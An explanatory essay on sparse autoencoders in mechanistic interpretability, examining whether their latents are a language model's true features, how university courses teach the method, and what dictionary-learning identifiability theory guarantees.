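# Teaching sparse autoencoders: are the latents a network's true features?

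## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and the claim about true features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Many of these directions have meanings that people can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow. Much of the later work on language models builds on *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study at the AI company Anthropic that applied the method to a very small language model. A popular description of the results holds that the learned list is the set of "true features" in which the network represents its input.

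### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 activations per token. These form a vector, which is a point in a 512-dimensional space with one axis for each neuron.

Neural networks would be easy to interpret if every neuron represented one thing. Some neurons in vision networks nearly do, such as those that detect curves, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. One neuron in the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in the vision network Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons like these polysemantic.

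A neuron's axis is only one direction among many, though, and meaning may lie along others. Word embeddings, which represent single words as vectors, gave an early example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) builds on the general form of this idea, the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every feature has a direction, and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The features may depend on the text in very complicated ways, because only the last step, from features to activations, has to be linear.

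Neurons can be polysemantic simply because feature directions don't line up with the neuron axes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features, even though the features don't interfere with each other and no information is lost. The superposition hypothesis makes the further claim that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

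### The superposition hypothesis

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is present, every feature whose direction overlaps with it seems slightly present too.

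Whether sharing dimensions is worth the interference depends on how often features occur together. Shi and colleagues consider the smallest case, where two features share a single number h. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. They store the features in opposite directions, h = f₁ − f₂, and read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and both look absent. That happens with probability p² and produces two errors, so the expected squared error is 2p². Using h for one feature and dropping the other gives an expected squared error of p. For features that occur one time in a hundred, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 with dropping.

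Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to find out whether such sharing arises by itself. They made up the features, so they knew the right answer: each was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezed the list of features x into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and tried to restore it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Errors on important features counted for more. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two opposite pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon:

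```
              1
              |
              |
              |
  5           |           2
   `--..__    |    __..--'
          `--.o.--'
             / \
            /   \
          /       \
         /         \
       4             3
```

Suppose each of the five arrows has length 1. The table gives the reading along each arrow, first when only feature 1 is present at full strength and then when features 1 and 3 both are.

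| Present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Subtracting 0.31 from every reading in the upper row and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1, reduced to 0.69. Doing the same to the lower row leaves only feature 2, which is not present in the input. Five features fit into two dimensions as long as they are rarely active together.

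Superposition does occur in this toy network, but it remains a hypothesis for trained language models, and some researchers criticize it. Elhage and colleagues themselves said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a language model does store features this way, an outsider sees only the activation vectors. Both the directions and the strengths are unknown. An SAE estimates the two together by approximating each activation vector x as

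x ≈ x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ + b

Here each dⱼ is a direction of length 1 in the activation space, zⱼ is the amount of it in this particular input (never negative), and b is a constant offset. The directions together form the dictionary. There are usually many more of them than x has dimensions, and on any one input nearly all the zⱼ are zero. An encoder computes the amounts:

z = σ(Wx + c)

The matrix W and the vector c are learned, and σ is a simple function that sets most entries to zero. One latent is one unit of this machine, with a row of W that decides when it fires and a direction dⱼ that it adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large collection of activation vectors:

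L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty S, which increases as the latents become more active, and the constant λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions.

Bricken and colleagues preferred a sparse autoencoder to stronger methods for finding sparse decompositions because a stronger method might find features that the language model cannot read from its own activations. The autoencoder's encoder is a matrix multiplication followed by a simple cut-off, which is roughly what one of the model's own layers can do. According to Shi and colleagues, later proponents of this argument did not test it.

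Four designs recur in the literature, and they differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and adds the sum of all latent values, the L1 norm, to the loss.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so that some inputs use more latents than others.
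- A JumpReLU SAE sets every value below a threshold to zero, learns a separate threshold for each latent, and adds the number of active latents to the loss.

The later designs address a flaw in the ReLU version. Its L1 penalty applies to the size of a latent's value as well as its presence, so training shrinks the values and makes the reconstruction worse. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) avoids the shrinkage by penalising the number of active latents directly. TopK has a different weakness, since it uses the same number of latents on every input, however much there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes that rule, and the resulting SAE used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others.

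These are all variations on one objective. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that choosing between ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK amounts to choosing a sparsity penalty, even when the loss contains no explicit one. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs usually have an extra loss term, with a small weight, which trains latents that have stopped firing to reconstruct the error the others leave. This is meant to keep the whole dictionary in use.

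### Width, L0 and explained variance

Three numbers describe a finished SAE. Its width is the number of latents in the dictionary. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Its explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation vector. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than always answering with the average.

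The designer picks an SAE's width before training starts. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models, with widths from about 16,000 to about a million. The collection has over 30 million latents, though the researchers warn that many of them probably overlap. We can't infer the number of features in Gemma 2 from that total.

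Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs of different widths on one layer of GPT-2 Small. From the narrowest (768 latents) to the widest (98,304), the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. A wider dictionary thus gave a better reconstruction with about the same number of active latents.

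Good scores on error and sparsity don't show whether the latents are the right ones. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of success as convenient as the test loss in ordinary machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. A year later, Lieberum and colleagues still saw no consensus on a reliable measure.

### Three meanings of "feature"

Part of the trouble is that "feature" can mean three things in the interpretability literature: a property of the input, such as being written in Arabic script; the pattern of activity by which a network represents that property, such as a direction in one of its layers; or a unit of an SAE. Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed keeping "feature" for the property and its representation and calling the SAE's unit a "latent". Lieberum and colleagues adopted "latent" in *Gemma Scope*, noting that earlier papers had normally used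 "feature" for SAE units as well.

One latent in the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues fires mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. Yet it doesn't fire on several occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another latent specific to Arabic script fires instead. The network may have one Arabic-script feature that the SAE has split in two, or it may have two features. Calling the main latent "the Arabic feature" assumes an answer without testing it.

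A feature, as distinct from a latent, is a property of the input that the network represents, and whether a latent matches a feature is an open question for each latent. This definition is still loose. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, which would admit arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", and counting only properties that people understand, which would exclude any that a network discovers before people do. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

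### The claim in four parts

Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is really composed of "true features" or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought it suggestive that dictionaries from two separately trained networks contained many similar latents. Leask and colleagues tested a more precise claim, that SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic. They argue that SAEs do not. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the opposite view in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, with a uniqueness theorem and new experiments.

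Together with the assumption that latents match features at all, the claim that an SAE finds a network's true features has four parts:

1. Each latent is a real feature: the network represents the property that the latent picks out.
2. Each latent is indivisible: it is not a compound of simpler features.
3. The list is complete: the dictionary omits no feature that the network represents at that layer.
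4. Another training run would give the same list, apart from the order of its entries.

Each part of the claim can be false while the others are true. A dictionary might contain only real, indivisible features but miss half of the features the network has. Two training runs might learn exactly the same latents, even though those latents are compounds of several features. A feature can also be real to different degrees, since activations can contain information that the network never uses. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, from the claim that it is statistically encoded to the claim that it explains what the network does in new situations. Evidence for a lower level does not establish a higher one.

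The loss has no term for any of the four. It rewards accurate reconstruction, sparse activity and, in some designs, the use of idle latents.

The first part of the claim is that the latents are real. The SAE is trained only on activation vectors, not on what the network later does with them. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that a latent could in theory reflect a pattern in the training text that plays no role in the network's working. Because effects on the output play no part in the SAE's training, they use those effects as an independent check. When they removed the contribution of the Arabic-script latent, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. This is good evidence that this latent is connected to what the network does, but it does not address the other three parts of the claim.

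If a sparse autoencoder is wide enough, its training loss can favour latents that represent combinations of features over latents that represent indivisible ones. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and each shape, represents a blue square with two active latents (an L0 of 2). A dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one (an L0 of 1). Both reconstruct every coloured shape exactly. An L1 penalty also favours the second dictionary. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the penalty drops from 2 to √2, about 1.41.

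A sparse autoencoder can reach a lower loss by leaving out some of the network's features. Under a penalty of λ for each active latent, a latent of strength z whose direction is perpendicular to the others removes z² from the squared error and adds λ to the penalty. Including a feature whose strength never exceeds √λ therefore does not lower the loss. If a second training run produces a different dictionary with the same loss, the training objective gives no reason to prefer either one.

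None of this refutes the claim, because a method can recover something that isn't a term in its loss. For example, the least-squares loss has no term for the true slope of a line, but minimizing it recovers that slope when the data come from a line plus well-behaved noise. The case for true features needs a similar condition under which minimizing the autoencoder's loss recovers them, and evidence that trained networks meet it.

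## What courses tell students about sparse autoencoders

Teachers of interpretability seldom state all four parts of the claim about true features, but slides, tutorials and study guides contain phrases that imply some of them. The plainest example is in an online tutorial. *mechanistic interpretability part 2* (2025) argues that single neurons are misleading and that finding "the true, monosemantic features" requires other techniques, such as sparse autoencoders. A monosemantic unit, unlike a polysemantic one, responds to only one thing.

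### Wording on slides and in tutorials

University lecturers are more guarded, though not on every slide. In *Interpretability*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Minneker (2026) introduces SAEs with the heading that they "decompose superposed features into interpretable units". The slide's example is a neuron that fires for "France", "cheese" and "revolution". With an SAE, the slide shows feature 107 for France the country and feature 238 for dairy products. Minneker presents each latent here as a feature, not as a candidate that still needs testing.

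A later slide lists SAEs under "What works today" and describes them as a breakthrough in dealing with superposition. Students then vote on whether several claims work, are open or are wishful thinking, including the claim that SAE features correspond to concepts people can interpret. On the next slide, about open problems, Minneker writes that SAEs help but that we don't know if they fully resolve superposition. A student who goes back only to the slide that explains SAEs will see the claim without this doubt.

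Minneker also ranks evidence on five levels, from behavioural testing at the bottom to causal experiments at the top. The closing summary says students should know where SAEs belong in this ranking, but the ranking doesn't include them. They could go on more than one level, since reading the texts that most activate a latent gives descriptive evidence, while removing the latent and measuring the change in the output gives causal evidence.

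In *Dictionary learning and SAE*, Zhong (2026), at the University of Wisconsin, uses a table to compare the language of signal processing with that of language-model research. In the signal-processing column, the coefficients represent which elements of the dictionary are present in a signal. In the other column, the same coefficients become "individual, monosemantic concepts", with the Golden Gate Bridge as the example. The mathematics is the same in both columns, so the second description adds a claim about meaning. According to a note on the slide, Google's Gemini 3 wrote the table's first draft. Zhong is more careful on another slide, which describes a dictionary that encodes monosemantic concepts as the "ideal result".

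*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs with up to 34 million latents to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One of these, the Golden Gate Bridge latent, is named after the subject of the texts on which it fires most strongly. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one reader objects that when this latent fires, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge, and worries that such names give a false sense of security.

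Weak activations are also a problem for a rule in *Sparse Autoencoders*, a chapter of an online textbook. The chapter states that if latents 47, 892 and 3,041 are non-zero, "those are the features present in this input". The Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied is a counterexample. Where its activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, but where it was barely active, only 25% were, so the rule would be wrong for the other 75%.

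Other introductions mix confidence and caution to varying degrees. The self-study guide *Superposition & Features* has a chapter called "Sparse Autoencoders: The Solution" and another, two chapters later, on how to know whether an SAE worked. Google PAIR, a team that publishes interactive explanations of machine learning, invites readers to search for features in Gemma Scope and ends by admitting that there is still a lot researchers don't understand about SAEs.

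These examples are a small, unrepresentative sample of what teachers have published. Slides also omit what lecturers say aloud. Minneker's slides, for example, include the claims students vote on but not the suggested answers, which the instructor gives in class. None of this material measures what students come to believe. One reader's notes, *CAIAC Papers Week 4* (2025), describe the core insight of *Towards Monosemanticity* as decomposing polysemantic neurons into monosemantic features, but one person's notes can't replace a survey.

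### The ARENA exercise with five features

ARENA, a programme that trains people for technical work on AI safety, lets its students check an SAE against known features. They train an SAE with five latents on the two-dimensional activations of Elhage and colleagues' pentagon network. Some latents die early in training and leave a feature without a match. The students fix this by resampling, which means periodically finding dead latents and resetting them. Bricken and colleagues also used resampling, and reset dead latents to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. By the end of the students' training run, every copy of the SAE accurately represents all five features.

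This success shows that the training objective can lead to the right dictionary, but the students can recognise it only because they made the data. Five features in a plane are also few enough that they can check by eye whether a latent points along each arrow of the pentagon. With a real model, according to arena-in-12-weeks' *SAEs on real models*, part of an unsigned study guide to ARENA, people have only activations and behaviour, and the SAE's dictionary is a proposal that they then test.

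The choice of five latents also helps. A sixth latent could lower the L1 penalty by representing a combination of features, as in Leask and colleagues' example of the coloured shapes. When the neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both present at full strength, a latent that points halfway between them cuts the penalty from 2 to 2 cos 36°, or about 1.62, provided the encoder can tell the combination apart from its parts. With only four latents, at least one feature would have no latent of its own. ARENA's students avoid both problems because they know how many features there are, which nobody knows for a language model.

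Sankaran's (2026) lecture notes, *Sparse Autoencoders*, deliberately give the SAE three latents for synthetic data made from two true directions and a little noise. Students have to work out for themselves how they would compare the learned amounts with the true ones. The example is even smaller than ARENA's, but it is closer to real use in the respect that matters, because the SAE's designer has guessed the number of features wrongly.

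Researchers ran into the distance between toy data and language models early on. In 2022, three researchers at the AI company Conjecture tested simple SAEs on a toy dataset in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They trained many SAEs with different widths and sparsity penalties and scored each by its mean max cosine similarity:

MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

This score averages, over the n true directions fᵢ, the cosine of the angle between fᵢ and the nearest learned direction dⱼ. A score of 1 means that every true feature has an exact match in the dictionary. Surplus latents don't lower the score, so even a score of 1 doesn't show that every latent is a true feature.

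*Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, a later repetition of the toy experiment, reports that the method worked on the simulated data but struggled on real models. In their 2023 slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge acknowledge substantial differences between the toy data and the language-model data in their first report. They then tried a tiny language model, with 64 neurons in the layer they studied, and got results much more like those on the toy data. So the founders of this line of work did not take the toy result as proof for language models, and they said so at the time. Synthetic tests at a more realistic scale came later.

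ARENA also distinguishes latents from true features in its wording. arena-in-12-weeks describes the course as strict about keeping "feature" and "latent" apart once students move on to real models. According to the guide, separate words keep students from "silently assuming every SAE direction corresponds to a real feature". But the guide itself calls a latent a feature a few lines later, when it sends students to Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, to find "one feature that looks semantic". The glossary in the guide's *Superposition & toy models* also defines a feature as a human-meaningful property, although the toy network's features are random numbers.

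### Caveats in the founding papers

The strong wording was already in the research. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) wrote in the abstract of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that their work indicates it is "possible to resolve superposition in language models". Minneker's slide on open problems is more cautious.

Bricken and colleagues' central claim was that SAEs can extract units significantly more monosemantic than neurons. They did not believe their latents were completely monosemantic, and suspected that some polysemanticity remained in the weak activations. They also said they had cherry-picked the latents they examined most closely, including those for Arabic script and DNA, because these were easier to analyse.

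*Towards Monosemanticity* describes the question of how much of the layer its latents explained as the one it was "least able to answer". To estimate this, it replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the language model predicted text. With 4,096 latents, the damage was 21% of that caused by zeroing the layer's activations, so the SAE recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5% in a run with a low sparsity penalty. The paper warns that such percentages can mislead, because it expects a long tail of features, with each further gain requiring more features than the last. An SAE that recovers 79% of the layer's contribution may therefore have found far less than 79% of the features.

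Bricken and colleagues also use the phrase "true features", but as part of a conjecture, whereas the tutorial presents "the true, monosemantic features" as what the method finds. When they enlarged the dictionary from 512 latents to 4,096, one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three, and at 16,384 latents there were many more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. They also allowed that the L1 penalty might be producing overly specific latents like these, although they thought that the network probably makes such distinctions to some extent. Under some of the theories they considered, how many features there are may not be a well-posed question.

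Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their dictionary of 34 million. In the abstract of a later version of their paper, they wrote that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether it faithfully captures the model's computations. The original web version opens without that abstract, so a lecturer who reads only its first page will miss the warning.

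Minneker's slide summarizes each Anthropic study in one line. According to the first, Bricken and colleagues extracted thousands of interpretable features from "Claude's MLP layers" (the layers that contain a transformer's neurons). They actually studied a one-layer transformer built for research, which they chose partly because a small model probably has fewer true features. According to the second line, the other study found millions of interpretable features, but that is the number of latents in its dictionaries, not the number that proved interpretable.

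The table compares the founding papers' main caveats with the written text of four sets of teaching materials.

| Caveat | Minneker | Zhong | Sankaran | arena-in-12-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some latents are not monosemantic | Only as a class vote | Only by implication ("ideal result") | Yes, with a way to test it | Yes |
| The dictionary misses features | Says it is unknown whether SAEs fully resolve superposition | No | Yes | No |
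| The reconstruction loses some of the model's performance | No | No | Not among the notes' two tests | Yes |
| Concepts split across several latents | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Sankaran's lecture notes include more of the caveats than the two slide decks do. After explaining how to use a language model to describe each latent, Sankaran warns that neither the latents nor their descriptions show "whether the features are good", and then gives two tests. Specificity is whether the text fits the description when the latent fires. Completeness is the share of a fixed list of concepts, such as the London boroughs or the chemical elements, for which the SAE has a latent. Sankaran concludes that a model can have a feature for which the SAE has no latent, which contradicts the third part of the claim about true features. All of this fits into the notes for an ordinary lecture, so lack of time doesn't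 explain why it is missing elsewhere.

### Critical readings

A lecturer can also leave the caveats to the reading list. Interpretability courses often assign critical readings, but most of these are not about SAEs. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a graduate reading group, assigns two essays by Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that question the field's most ambitious goals. The session on SAEs is eight weeks later, and its only reading is *Towards Monosemanticity*. MAIA's *Interpretability & Evals*, from a student programme at MIT, ends with Nanda's argument that interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI, and lists the SAE papers under further reading. BlueDot's *Mechanistic interpretability*, a unit of an online course, includes the essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* in its main resources, but the SAE papers are optional.

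These critiques concern what interpretability can do for safety. A student could agree with all of them and still believe that latents are the network's true features, or doubt that latents are features and still find SAEs useful.

UChicago's spring 2026 course on large language models has an assignment called "Roast or Toast", in which students criticise a paper or propose an extension. The course's session on SAEs lists three founding papers: *Toy Models of Superposition*, *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao and colleagues, 2024). Students who choose to criticise these papers have to find the arguments themselves. For the session on how models recall facts, by contrast, the required reading includes a paper on a well-known method for locating facts and one that questions the idea of "knowledge neurons".

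Some courses spend little or no time on SAEs. Stanford's CS 221M mentions them in its description, but its published schedule centres on probes and causal methods and has no session on them. A research course at Northeastern University (2026) also has no week on SAEs, though its students read about superposition in the week on steering and may explore Neuronpedia for an assignment. The University of Maryland's *Selected Topics in Information Processing; Language Model Interpretability* (2025) gives SAEs two sessions under the heading "Superposition & other units of analysis", which at least presents latents as one choice of unit among several. A course may omit SAEs simply because it has other priorities, so their absence from a schedule doesn't imply a verdict on them.

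Another Northeastern University course, *Actionable Interpretability* (2026), comes closest to debating whether latents are a network's true features. It pairs *Scaling Monosemanticity* with *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), and assigns one student to praise the readings and another to criticise them. The second paper reports that SAEs get broadly similar quality scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights, across model sizes and layers. A random transformer has learned nothing, so these scores can't be evidence that latents capture what a network has learned.

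Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check in 2023, with a more favourable result. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their trained network and trained an SAE on the shuffled network's activations. Many of the resulting latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broader contexts. The researchers concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does. The two results may be compatible, because a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe and could get a high interpretability score even in a network that has learned nothing. If so, the evidence for learned structure comes from Bricken and colleagues' comparison of the latents they read, and a trained network's high interpretability score is weak evidence of it until someone computes the same score for a random network.

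## What theory guarantees and what it does not

ARENA's students could check their SAE against known features, but a real network's features aren't known. The closest substitute would be a proof that only one dictionary fits the network's activations. Mathematicians call a dictionary identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it, up to the order and scale of its entries. The scale can't be determined because doubling a direction and halving the amount of it in each activation leaves the data unchanged.

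The best theoretical argument that an SAE could find a network's true features comes from proofs that such features can be recovered from idealised data. These proofs assume that the data is exactly sparse, that the feature directions are far enough from linearly dependent, and that features occur together in enough different combinations.

### When sparse data determine their dictionary

In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) assume that each data vector is y = Aa, with no noise. The m columns of the matrix A are the feature directions in an n-dimensional space. The vector a lists the strengths of the features and is k-sparse, meaning that at most k of its entries are nonzero.

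They require the directions to satisfy the spark condition: if Aa = Aa′ and both a and a′ are k-sparse, then a = a′. This means two different sparse combinations of features never produce the same activations. The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with all weights nonzero, equals zero. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) writes the condition as k < spark(A)/2, so every set of 2k directions must be linearly independent.

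The pentagon network meets this condition only for k = 1, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Features 1 and 3 at full strength produce the same activation vector as feature 2 at strength 0.62. Even someone who knew all five directions could not tell from the activations which case had occurred.

More dimensions make the condition much easier to meet. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every matrix satisfies it when the number of dimensions, n, is at least twice the number of active features, k. In a layer with 768 dimensions, that allows up to 384 active features at a time. Exceptions occur only when there is an exact coincidence, such as one feature's direction being the sum of three others. Checking a particular large dictionary for such coincidences is NP-hard, so nobody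 has a fast general method.

With these definitions, one of Hillar and Sommer's theorems goes as follows. Let A satisfy the spark condition for some k smaller than m. For every possible set of k features, draw k + 1 data vectors in which only those features are active, with independent strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, every other n × m matrix B that reproduces all the data from k-sparse codes has the same columns as A, apart from order and scale. In symbols:

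if Aaᵢ = Bbᵢ for every i, then A = BPD and bᵢ = PDaᵢ

where P reorders the entries and D rescales them.

The case k = 2 shows why the variety of combinations matters. Data vectors that contain only features 1 and 2 fill part of one plane, and those that contain only features 1 and 3 fill part of another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. If features 1 and 2 always occurred together, the data would determine their plane but not their directions within it.

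The theorem assumes k + 1 vectors for each possible combination of k active features. For ten features with two active at a time, that is 135 vectors. For 4,096 features with 40 active, it is about 10⁹⁸, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors. The amount the theorem assumes is sufficient but not necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that the data need not include every combination, and in their simulations of small cases, a small fraction of their own theoretical sample size was nearly always enough.

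Training may not find the dictionary even if it is unique. Hillar and Sommer left open the question of when a learning algorithm converges to it. Their theorem also assumes that the strengths vary and that the two dictionaries have the same number of entries.

### A latent for a feature that does not exist

Suppose a network has two features, with perpendicular directions of length 1. Each feature is present on 30% of inputs, independently of the other, and always with strength 1. The activation vector x = (x₁, x₂) is therefore (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). A dictionary with one latent per feature reconstructs all four exactly.

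Now add a third latent for the pair, with the direction (1, 1)/√2. The following ReLU encoder uses it:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

z₃ = √2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

When only one feature is present, its latent is 1 and the other two are zero. When both are present, the first two latents are zero and the third is √2, which reconstructs (1, 1). The table compares the L0 and L1 of the two dictionaries.

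| Features present | Probability | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | L1, two latents | L1, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 0.42 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.09 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.414 |
| Mean | | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.547 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the input exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the dictionary with the invented latent under either L0 or L1. In Leask and colleagues' example, every input had both a colour and a shape, whereas here the two features are unrelated and occur together no more often than expected by chance. The other latents also change meaning. The first now fires only when feature 1 is present without feature 2.

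The saving is small for rare features. If each feature is present with probability p, the pair latent saves p² active latents per input on average, which is 0.0001 for p = 1%. An SAE with a limited number of latents would usually gain more by using one for a real feature it has not yet covered.

The theorem does not apply to the example because the features' strengths are fixed. All inputs with both features are the same point, (1, 1), whereas the theorem requires them to fill a plane. The larger dictionary has one entry for each nonzero vector in the data. Garfinkle and Hillar point out that any guarantee needs an upper limit on dictionary size to exclude such trivial solutions.

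If the strengths instead vary uniformly between 0 and 1, the encoder above is no longer exact. On the input (0.8, 0.6), it gives z₁ = 0.2, z₂ = 0 and z₃ = 0.4√2, which reconstruct (0.6, 0.4). Reconstructing an input with both features exactly takes two latents, with or without the invented one, because the pair direction alone fits only inputs with equal strengths, which have probability zero. The same is true of any finite dictionary, because each direction fits only inputs on a single line in the plane. An input with one feature needs just one latent if the dictionary contains that feature's direction. The lowest possible mean L0 is therefore 0.60, and every dictionary that reaches it contains both true directions, which is a simple uniqueness result.

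An L1 penalty gives no such protection. For the input (0.8, 0.6), the penalty is 1.4 with the true latents but only about 1.05 with 0.2 of the first latent and 0.6√2 of the invented pair latent, which also reconstructs the input exactly. Averaged over all inputs, the pair latent would lower the penalty from 0.300 to 0.282.

In this example, however, a one-layer ReLU encoder cannot compute the amounts that would lower the L1 penalty. Those amounts require the pair latent to be zero whenever only one feature is present and positive whenever both are. But any input that contains both features, with strengths that add up to 1 or less, lies on a straight line between two single-feature inputs. A ReLU latent that is zero at both ends of a line is zero all along it, so the pair latent would be zero for these inputs too.

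### Noise and surplus latents

A real SAE never reconstructs its activations perfectly, and its designer has to guess the width. Garfinkle and Hillar's version of the theorem allows for both. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered directions is at most a constant times the noise. They also prove that, given more data, the same guarantee holds for the dictionary with the fewest active entries in total. Minimizing that total is closer to the training objective of an SAE with an L0 penalty.

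With surplus entries, the guarantee covers only part of the dictionary. Suppose each of the m features appears in r of the combinations that the theorem uses, and the learned dictionary has M entries. Then at least

m − (r − 1)(M − m)

of the true directions are in it. Imagine 100 features in a 10 × 10 grid, where the ten features in any row or column can be active together, so that r = 2. A dictionary with 110 entries must contain at least 90 of the true directions. With 200 entries, the guaranteed number is zero. Whenever inputs have more than one active feature, this guarantee runs out by the time the dictionary is twice as large as the true one, if not before. A sufficiently wide dictionary can give each combination of features latents of its own.

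Nobody knows how many features a language model's layer has, so nobody can check whether an SAE is within this limit. Exceeding it doesn't prove that the SAE is wrong, since Garfinkle and Hillar's conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar were also trying to explain why different algorithms, trained on different sets of natural images, learn similar edge-like patterns. Peng and colleagues make a newer case for uniqueness with their theory of atomic features.

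### Theories of the autoencoder itself

Classical theorems compare dictionaries but do not address how an autoencoder computes its codes. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse a simplified SAE with no bias or sparsity penalty, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. The features are independent and equally frequent, and those that share dimensions form opposite pairs or polygons, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks.

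In this setting, Cui and colleagues derive a formula for an optimal SAE whose directions are the true ones, but the strengths it returns can still be wrong. In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest latent belongs to the weakest feature. In another example, three features with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 form a triangle, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

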